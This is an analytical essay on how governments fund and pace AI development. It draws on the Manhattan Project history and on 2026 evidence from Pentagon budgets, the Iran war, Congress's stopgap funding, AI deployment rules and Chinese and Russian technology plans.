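In the summer of 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, noticed that the heat of a nuclear explosion might set off a reaction in the air or the sea that would spread around the world. His colleagues' calculations convinced them that this could not happen. They were right, but Ord points out that wartime secrecy kept outsiders from checking the work, and that the physicists who did it wanted the bomb to go ahead. In 1954 American scientists had much longer to prepare their prediction for the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test, but the explosion was three times as powerful as they expected because they had wrongly assumed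 that one form of lithium would contribute nothing. Ord doubts that the 1942 calculations were reliable enough, given the stakes.

The main argument against slowing down is that a rival will build the technology anyway, and might take less care. In 1942 the Allies had good reason to think this about Germany. But the argument depends on knowing something about the rival, and beliefs about rivals can be very wrong, as they were in the Cold War missile gap. In a less familiar example from Ord, scientists realised after the first American reactor ran in December 1942 that reactors could make radioactive material for poisoning food, and feared that Germany had been running reactors for years. By mid-1943 some of the best of them were working out which substances would poison people most effectively and how to spread them. They stopped only when further analysis suggested that Germany was unlikely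 to try it.

Governments probably know more about their rivals in AI than the Allies knew about Germany, because companies sell their models and anyone can test them. They know much less about unreleased models. Better information wouldn't always slow a race. Ord thinks that if German leaders had known about the American bomb program in 1942, they would very probably have expanded their own.

### The atomic bomb as a guide

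Ord compared the history of the bomb to a traveller's account of a nearby country, which can alert readers to dangers but is not "a map to one's destination". In November 2022 he expected that companies might do much of the work of developing AI, and that expectation has held up very well. He also hoped there would be no arms race like the one for the bomb, because the world was not on the brink of total war and the new technologies were not weapons. That hope has held up less well, since rivalry with China is now a common argument for building AI quickly.

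Ord also cautions that his list of the people who shaped the bomb, which includes Oliphant, favours those who turned out to have large effects. Other scientists presumably lobbied just as hard for weapons that never worked, and few historians write about them. Anyone who relied on the list would therefore overestimate how much one determined person could change the course of AI.

The wartime technologies are famous because they worked, so they are a poor guide to how often ambitious programs succeed. Frontier models already work, which makes this less of a problem for AI than it would be for an untested idea. It is a bigger problem for predictions that AI will transform the balance of power, since people made similar predictions about many weapons that are now forgotten.

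Ord recommends studying several cases to avoid fitting a theory to one of them. Some of his suggestions, such as the space race and codebreaking at Bletchley Park, also involved teams working urgently towards a definite goal. Semiconductors are different, because many companies improved them in small steps over decades. A country that was a year behind in chips could often buy them from the leader in the meantime, which was not possible with atomic bombs in 1946.

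Frontier AI has mostly developed like semiconductors so far, with private money and frequent improvements that competitors soon match. Its development would look more like the bomb's if one developer automated AI research and pulled far ahead before anyone else could copy the method. The doubling of OpenAI's success rate between March and October 2026 is consistent with either path. A government that has studied only the bomb will prepare for a sudden jump. If progress stays gradual, the government may pay far too much for a lead that rivals erase within a year or two.

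## Where government money and effort on AI are going in 2026

In 2026 the United States began a war that its president expected to finish within weeks, while its armed forces were under orders to adopt AI as fast as they could. If an over-optimistic forecast can still leave an important technology underfunded, the Pentagon's accounts are a good place to look for evidence. But a government can also misjudge how long its rivalry with China will last or how soon AI will advance. Evidence of those mistakes would lie outside the Pentagon's accounts, in neglected testing or an unnecessary race.

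### A five-week forecast and a forty-week war

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February. The next day, President Donald Trump told the New York Times that the war would take "four to five weeks" (Mahnken, 2026, *The American Military's Coming Marathon*). The heaviest fighting lasted 39 days, close to his estimate, and ended in a ceasefire. But the two sides kept striking each other, the ceasefire broke down in July, and by early December the war had lasted forty weeks.

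Estimates of what it had cost the American military kept rising:

| Date in 2026 | Estimate | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | $29 billion | Pentagon comptroller |
| 23 June | $34–42 billion | CSIS |
| Early September | over $42 billion | American Enterprise Institute |
| Mid-October | at least $47.1 billion | US Central Command |

The October figure comes from CBS News' *Iran war has cost $47 billion, U.S. military says* (2026). It leaves out repairs to bases that Iran damaged, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran war has cost Pentagon more than $47B* (2026). In June, CSIS's *The War May Be Ending. What Did Epic Fury Cost?* (2026) estimated those repairs at $4 billion to $9.4 billion, so the full cost by October was probably over $50 billion.

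Even that is only about 5% of the roughly $1 trillion defence budget, but it caused trouble because the Pentagon generally can't move money between accounts without permission from Congress. Training, fuel, travel and repairs come out of the operations and maintenance account. By July, parts of the Navy's and Air Force's operating money were due to run out within weeks, and the Pentagon was cancelling exercises and draining maintenance budgets, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The Pentagon, sinking billions into Iran, is quickly running short on cash* (2026).

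### Did the war take money from AI software?

The same account also pays for AI software. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, argues that the war drained the account just as the president was ordering the whole national security establishment to adopt AI. Lackey discloses that he is an executive at Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to the military.

Lackey is right that operating money was short. Winkie (2026), in *Iran war spending drains US military budgets, triggering cancelled trainings, delayed maintenance*, reports that the Navy's top officer told Congress in May that he had to limit exercises, flying hours and training for recruits. One Army headquarters in Texas lost nearly $292 million from its training budget. But these cuts fell on training rather than software, and Lackey doesn't name any AI contract that the military cancelled or postponed.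 Todd Harrison, a budget expert quoted by Winkie, says outsiders can't track the Pentagon's spending in real time, so Lackey's claim is hard to prove or disprove.

It is also unclear how much of the shortage the war caused. In its June estimate, CSIS attributed $26.1 billion to munitions, which the services normally buy from procurement accounts. Extra deployments and operations cost less than $1 billion, because crews' pay and most running costs were already in the budget. Higher fuel prices and tighter security added $1.5 billion. By those figures, the war took only about $2.4 billion from operating accounts, not counting repairs.

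A few weeks later, CSIS's *War Costs Make Up a Third of the $87.6 Billion Supplemental Request* (2026) gave a very different split. On 24 June the White House had asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency money, including $67.1 billion for the Pentagon. CSIS divided the Pentagon's share so that the war-related part would match the $30 billion that the White House budget director said the war had cost. The two figures match only if all $17.3 billion of "operational costs" and just $7.6 billion of munitions were for the war. Adding fuel, readiness and National Guard costs would bring the burden on operating accounts to about $21 billion, though some of that was for replacing lost aircraft. Lackey's claim is much more plausible if the true figure is near $21 billion than if it is near $2.4 billion.

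Some of the shortage had other causes. Beynon (2026), in *Army cuts training as service is short billions of dollars*, puts the Army's shortfall at $4 billion to $6 billion. The Pentagon asked Congress to let it move $4.3 billion between accounts, and CSIS thinks the request was probably because the Army had taken on more soldiers sooner than planned.

The emergency request would also have provided over $11 billion for emerging technology with no direct link to the war, including $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", according to DefenseScoop's *Trump’s budget supplemental would secure billions for munitions, emerging defense tech* (2026). Lackey objects that none of this was set aside for AI software, and he fears that commanders would spend any general relief on flying hours first. His worry about crowding out is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that anyone cut AI because they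 expected a short war.

The forecast may still have delayed the request for money, which came almost four months into the war. Leaders who expect to finish in five weeks have little reason to ask for emergency funds in the second week. But some officials were discussing a $200 billion request early in the campaign, so the government's private expectations may have been gloomier than Trump's public ones. Private expectations were also gloomier than public ones during the Vietnam War.

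### What Congress did with the request

Congress was still arguing about money for the Iran war in early December. On 22 July the House voted 216 to 214 to adopt a $95 billion budget plan for the war and other priorities, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *House Republicans adopt $95 billion package for the Iran war* (2026). The plan was only a framework for later legislation, and the Senate's Republican leader doubted that it could pass there. Gould's *Officer Ousters, a Cash Crunch and Iran Attacks* (2026) reports that the House then passed a stopgap bill at the start of September. It kept the government running into December, mostly at existing spending levels, without the tens of billions the Pentagon wanted for the war.

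The next deadline was 11 December. Rainey (2026), in *Dems Prepare Government Funding Plan That Restricts Iran War*, reports that Democratic senators offered to provide billions for munitions if Republicans agreed to ban using new funds to attack Iran without authorization from Congress. The Senate's Republican leader was open to a deal, but the Republican chair of the House Appropriations Committee rejected any limit on the president.

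This deadlock could harm military AI more than the drain on operating accounts. For 2027 the administration requested $1.5 trillion for defence, including $350 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets a party pass a budget bill in the Senate with a simple majority. Most of the new AI money is in the reconciliation request. The Department of War's *DoW FY2027 Mandatory Funding Overview* lists $102.5 billion of the $350 billion under "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy". The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops drones and the software to coordinate them, received $225.9 million in 2026. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the Pentagon wants $54.6 billion for the group in 2027, only $1 billion of which is in the regular budget.

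Stopgap funding normally keeps a program at its existing level and pays for nothing new. Rosenberg (2026), in *White House Sends Congress 'Anomalies' Requests for Stopgap Funding*, reports that the White House asked for exceptions for 22 Pentagon programs, including missile defence, submarines and a new battleship. Without an exception or a full budget, the autonomous warfare group would receive less than half of one percent of its request.

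The war contributed to this, because many Democrats refused to support defence bills while it continued. But the war can't explain why the administration put the AI money in the part of its 2027 request least likely to pass, because the request was drawn up before the war began. Republicans were also hesitant about the $350 billion because they disagreed about what should be in it (Morgan 2026, *Congress struggles to avert US shutdown as Iran war divides lawmakers*). It's also unclear whether a group could sensibly spend about 240 times its previous budget in a year, so Congress may have had good reason to hold back some of the money.

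### Thirty days to deploy a model, a year to clear an engineer

The Pentagon's rush to deploy AI began before the war. *The Pentagon Is Going “AI First”* (Abou-Elias and Hartung, 2026) dates the order to become an "AI-first" force to 9 January, seven weeks before the first strikes. The strategy that followed set up seven "pace-setting projects" to bring AI into fighting, intelligence and administration within months. Their earlier article, *The Pentagon’s AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* (Abou-Elias and Hartung, 2026), quotes an instruction to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", which presumably means AI that doesn't quite behave as intended.

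Under new rules, the Pentagon must adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release, and a new board can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements that are not written into law (Kane and Chaudhry 2026, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*). In June a presidential memorandum repeated the deadline. It named assurance, or making sure that AI is reliable and controllable, as one of its four pillars, but did not assign the work to a particular office or direct any money to it.

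Testing can't keep up with that schedule. Companies release new models every few months, but a newly hired engineer waits most of a year for a security clearance, and a new government computing facility takes six to eighteen months to accredit, or more than two years if the system is classified or complex. The Pentagon also cut the staff of its independent testing office roughly in half in May 2025, and the office has since stopped overseeing nearly 100 programs. Congress authorized a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a committee to oversee AI, but the Pentagon missed the deadlines for all three.

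A 30-day deadline uses up the time of the few people who could do slower work, though it doesn't forbid that work as Göring's order did. Officials who must deploy something within a month will put off building a laboratory that wouldn't help until next year.

The lack of testing makes the consequences hard to measure. In 2024 evaluations, Maven, which helped the military choose targets in Iran, identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Nobody has published a newer comparison. Maven may have improved greatly since then, particularly because it now includes frontier language models. But American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war, and there is no public record of how accurate Maven's identifications were.

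The worst known error is the strike on an Iranian school that killed 156 people, including 120 children. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the evidence so far points to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases rather than a specific mistake by an AI system. This makes untested models a less likely cause and strengthens the case for slow, dull work on data.

Research spending is harder to compare than the large totals suggest. MeriTalk reports that the 2027 request includes $58.5 billion for AI and joint command systems, of which $46 billion is for a multi-year "sovereign AI arsenal". Science and technology would get $25.7 billion, but this covers batteries, hypersonic defence and other subjects as well as computing. MeriTalk separately reports that Pentagon research and development funding would decline under the request. That seems inconsistent with the $54.6 billion in research money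 for autonomous warfare, unless the decline is only in the regular budget.

Outside the Pentagon, the administration proposed in May 2025 to cut the National Science Foundation's budget from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion. The foundation funds much of America's basic computing research, and Congress refused most of the cut. The proposal came nine months before the Iran war, so, like the cuts to the testing office, it had nothing to do with expectations about how long that war would last.

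Testing AI models costs far less than the $102.5 billion that the Pentagon wants for new technology and autonomy. In 2023 Britain committed £100 million, little more than a thousandth of that sum, to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. The evaluation team in the earlier example was worth funding whether powerful AI arrived soon or late. The case for the Pentagon to fund testing is even clearer because it already uses the models.

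### The case for buying what works now

Kane and Chaudhry accept that many of the rules the Pentagon removed should have gone long ago. Security approval to run software on a military network can take twelve to eighteen months, by which time a frontier model is out of date. They would speed this up with provisional approvals, but keep a separate test of whether the model does what its maker claims. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, similarly concludes that the Pentagon should modernize testing and oversight rather than eliminate them.

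The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, argues more broadly against protecting long-term work, saying that the Pentagon spends too much on future systems and too little on weapons available now. The Iran war gives this some support. CSIS reports that American stocks of important missiles were already considered inadequate before the war, and the military then fired thousands of them. More money for AI research would not have refilled those stocks by the summer. A Tomahawk missile costs about $2.6 million, while a bomb with a guidance kit costs about $100,000 but requires an aircraft to get much closer to the target.

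But the CNAS argument is against expensive systems that are years away, such as the new battleship. It doesn't apply to testing a model soldiers already use, which is more like checking ammunition than inventing a new gun. It also doesn't remove the need for some slow preparation. Steckler points out that mass-producing autonomous drones would require factories and alternatives to Chinese parts that don't yet exist, and that a major war might not leave enough time to create them.

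### Who wants a Manhattan Project for AI

Some people want the government to go much further, because they think the contest with China will be short and give the winner a decisive advantage. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that is at least as good as people at almost all mental work. Earlier that year Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* that the government would need to be running such a project by about 2027 or 2028, because even a modest lead could decide a military contest.

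In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang oppose an open attempt to monopolize such a powerful technology, arguing that it would give China reason to sabotage the effort, for example through cyberattacks. Schmidt, a former head of Google, has himself compared AI's effect on war to that of nuclear weapons. Abou-Elias and Hartung are more sceptical that technology decides wars. They recall General Westmoreland's hopes for an "electronic battlefield" in Vietnam, which the Viet Cong defeated with fairly simple countermeasures.

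The government has not yet started anything on the scale these proposals imply. A program that took the same share of American GDP as the Manhattan Project did in its peak year would now cost around $125 billion a year. The "sovereign AI arsenal" would cost $46 billion over several years, and Congress may not approve it. In November 2025 Trump compared the urgency of another program, the Genesis Mission, to that of the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to use AI and government data to speed up scientific research. Private companies are already spending several times $125 billion a year on data centres, so a public crash program would add less than the wartime comparison suggests.

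China's published plans look more like preparation for a long contest. A state fund for the chip industry, set up in 2024 with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), is due to run for fifteen years. In March 2025 the government announced a venture fund for AI and other technologies, which it hoped would attract about a trillion yuan over twenty years. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mainly about spreading AI through the economy, with targets for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

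These plans are evidence against the claim that China is staking everything on reaching general intelligence first, but they can't rule it out. Public documents wouldn't reveal a secret military program, and Chinese companies are working hard on frontier models with their own money. A government that wanted to sprint later would also need slow investment in chips. The missile gap shows why a commitment of $125 billion a year should require better evidence than signs that a rival is ambitious.

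Kane and Chaudhry argue that military competition depends more on how widely armed forces adopt a technology than on who fields the most advanced version first. If they are right, training and data would be a better investment than a crash program for a single breakthrough at one giant laboratory. The case for the laboratory is strongest if AI begins to improve itself so quickly that latecomers can never catch up, and the two sides disagree mainly about whether that will happen.

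### Russia after its ten-day plan

Russia is a much clearer case of a government that expected a short war. Researchers at the Royal United Services Institute in London concluded in 2022, partly from captured plans, that Russia had planned to complete its invasion of Ukraine in ten days and be ready to annex the country by that August. Russia had also left about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves where Western governments could freeze them, which is consistent with expecting a short war.

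Russia's digital minister said that about 100,000 IT specialists, roughly a tenth of the total, had left the country by the end of 2022, although most of them still worked for Russian companies. Many left after the invasion, and others left after the government began calling up reservists that September. They left because of the war and the fear of conscription, and would have had at least as much reason to leave if Moscow had announced a long war from the start.

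To limit the damage, the Russian government offered IT companies tax relief in March 2022 and offered their employees deferments from military service. It also exempted many of those employees from the September call-up. These measures suggest that the government still considered advanced technology important.

Russia lost hardware mainly because of sanctions. After the invasion, TSMC stopped making Russian-designed processors and Nvidia stopped selling its AI chips in Russia. Russian factories could make only chips more than fifteen years behind the leaders, so they couldn't replace these supplies at any price Moscow was likely to pay. This is incapacity, in the terms used for the wartime cases. Steckler notes that Russia still gets some Nvidia processors for its drones on the grey market.

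The ten-day plan could still have made the shortage worse. A government that expected years of war and sanctions could have bought a large stock of AI chips in 2021, when it was legal and fairly easy. But the stockpile would have helped for only a few years, because AI chips age quickly, and a large order might have warned other governments. None of this shows that Russia cut AI research because it expected the war to be over by March. A historian would need budgets or orders from early 2022, before sanctions and emigration had their effect, that moved money away from AI for that reason.

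### Protecting slow work, and what it would cost

Governments could reduce the risk of all these mistakes with fairly ordinary budget rules, but each rule has a price.

One way to protect slow work is to give it its own budget line, so that officials can't spend the money on something more urgent. Lackey wants Congress to do this for AI software. Kane and Chaudhry want Congress to fund independent testing at universities and federally funded research centres. Testing has the stronger claim to a separate budget line, because software companies already lobby for their own products.

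Protecting some money from cuts makes the cuts elsewhere deeper. Suppose an account of 100 has a shortfall of 9. If everything shares the cut, each activity loses 9%. If 10 of the 100 is protected, everything else loses 10%, which is only slightly more. But if enough programs lobby successfully for the same protection that half the account is off limits, the rest loses 18%. Something like this happened in 2026. A 2025 law had given the Pentagon about $150 billion for weapons and industry. CSIS notes that the law contained no authority to transfer the money, so the Pentagon couldn't use it to cover the war without new legislation. That preserved the modernization programs at the expense of training.

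Staged funding, a version of the hedge, better suits programs that might not work. Kane and Chaudhry suggest giving one official two years and some budget authority to build up staff, computing power, data and testing, then asking Congress for dedicated money if the Pentagon hasn't moved enough of its own funds. They would judge the official on results such as engineers hired and cleared. The drawback is that if clearances take most of a year, a two-year trial leaves only a little over a year for work, so the two years should probably begin when the staff start work.

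A review also has to have consequences. The Pentagon was supposed to demonstrate its pace-setting projects by July, but it missed the deadline and by mid-August had said nothing about their progress. Cancelling a late project automatically would be too harsh, but its next payment could wait until someone outside the program had examined it.

The easiest rule to adopt would be to review forecasts on fixed dates. For a war, officials could write down the chance that it will last another three months, a year or five years, with the cost of each, and do this again every six weeks. The first review of the Iran war would have fallen on 11 April, ten weeks before the White House asked for money. In mid-July the war passed the median length of past wars, if the ceasefire counts, so by the base rate it had about a one in seven chance of lasting nearly five years. Officials reviewing the forecast then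 would have had to include 2027 in the budget. By August commanders were arguing about whether to keep forces in the region into that year, according to NOTUS's *Pentagon Pushes Back on Report of Military Concerns About Iran* (2026).

The same officials could review their forecasts of AI progress twice a year and check whether a 30-day deployment rule still makes sense if models are becoming more dangerous or harder to test.

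The drawbacks of these reviews are mostly political. A president who has promised a quick victory won't want to sign a document that gives a 15% chance of a five-year war, and an enemy who obtained it might decide to hold out. Officials could send the figures to Congress in secret, but then voters couldn't check them. Even with honest estimates, Congress might not have provided the money any sooner, since it spent more than five months arguing about the request it did receive.
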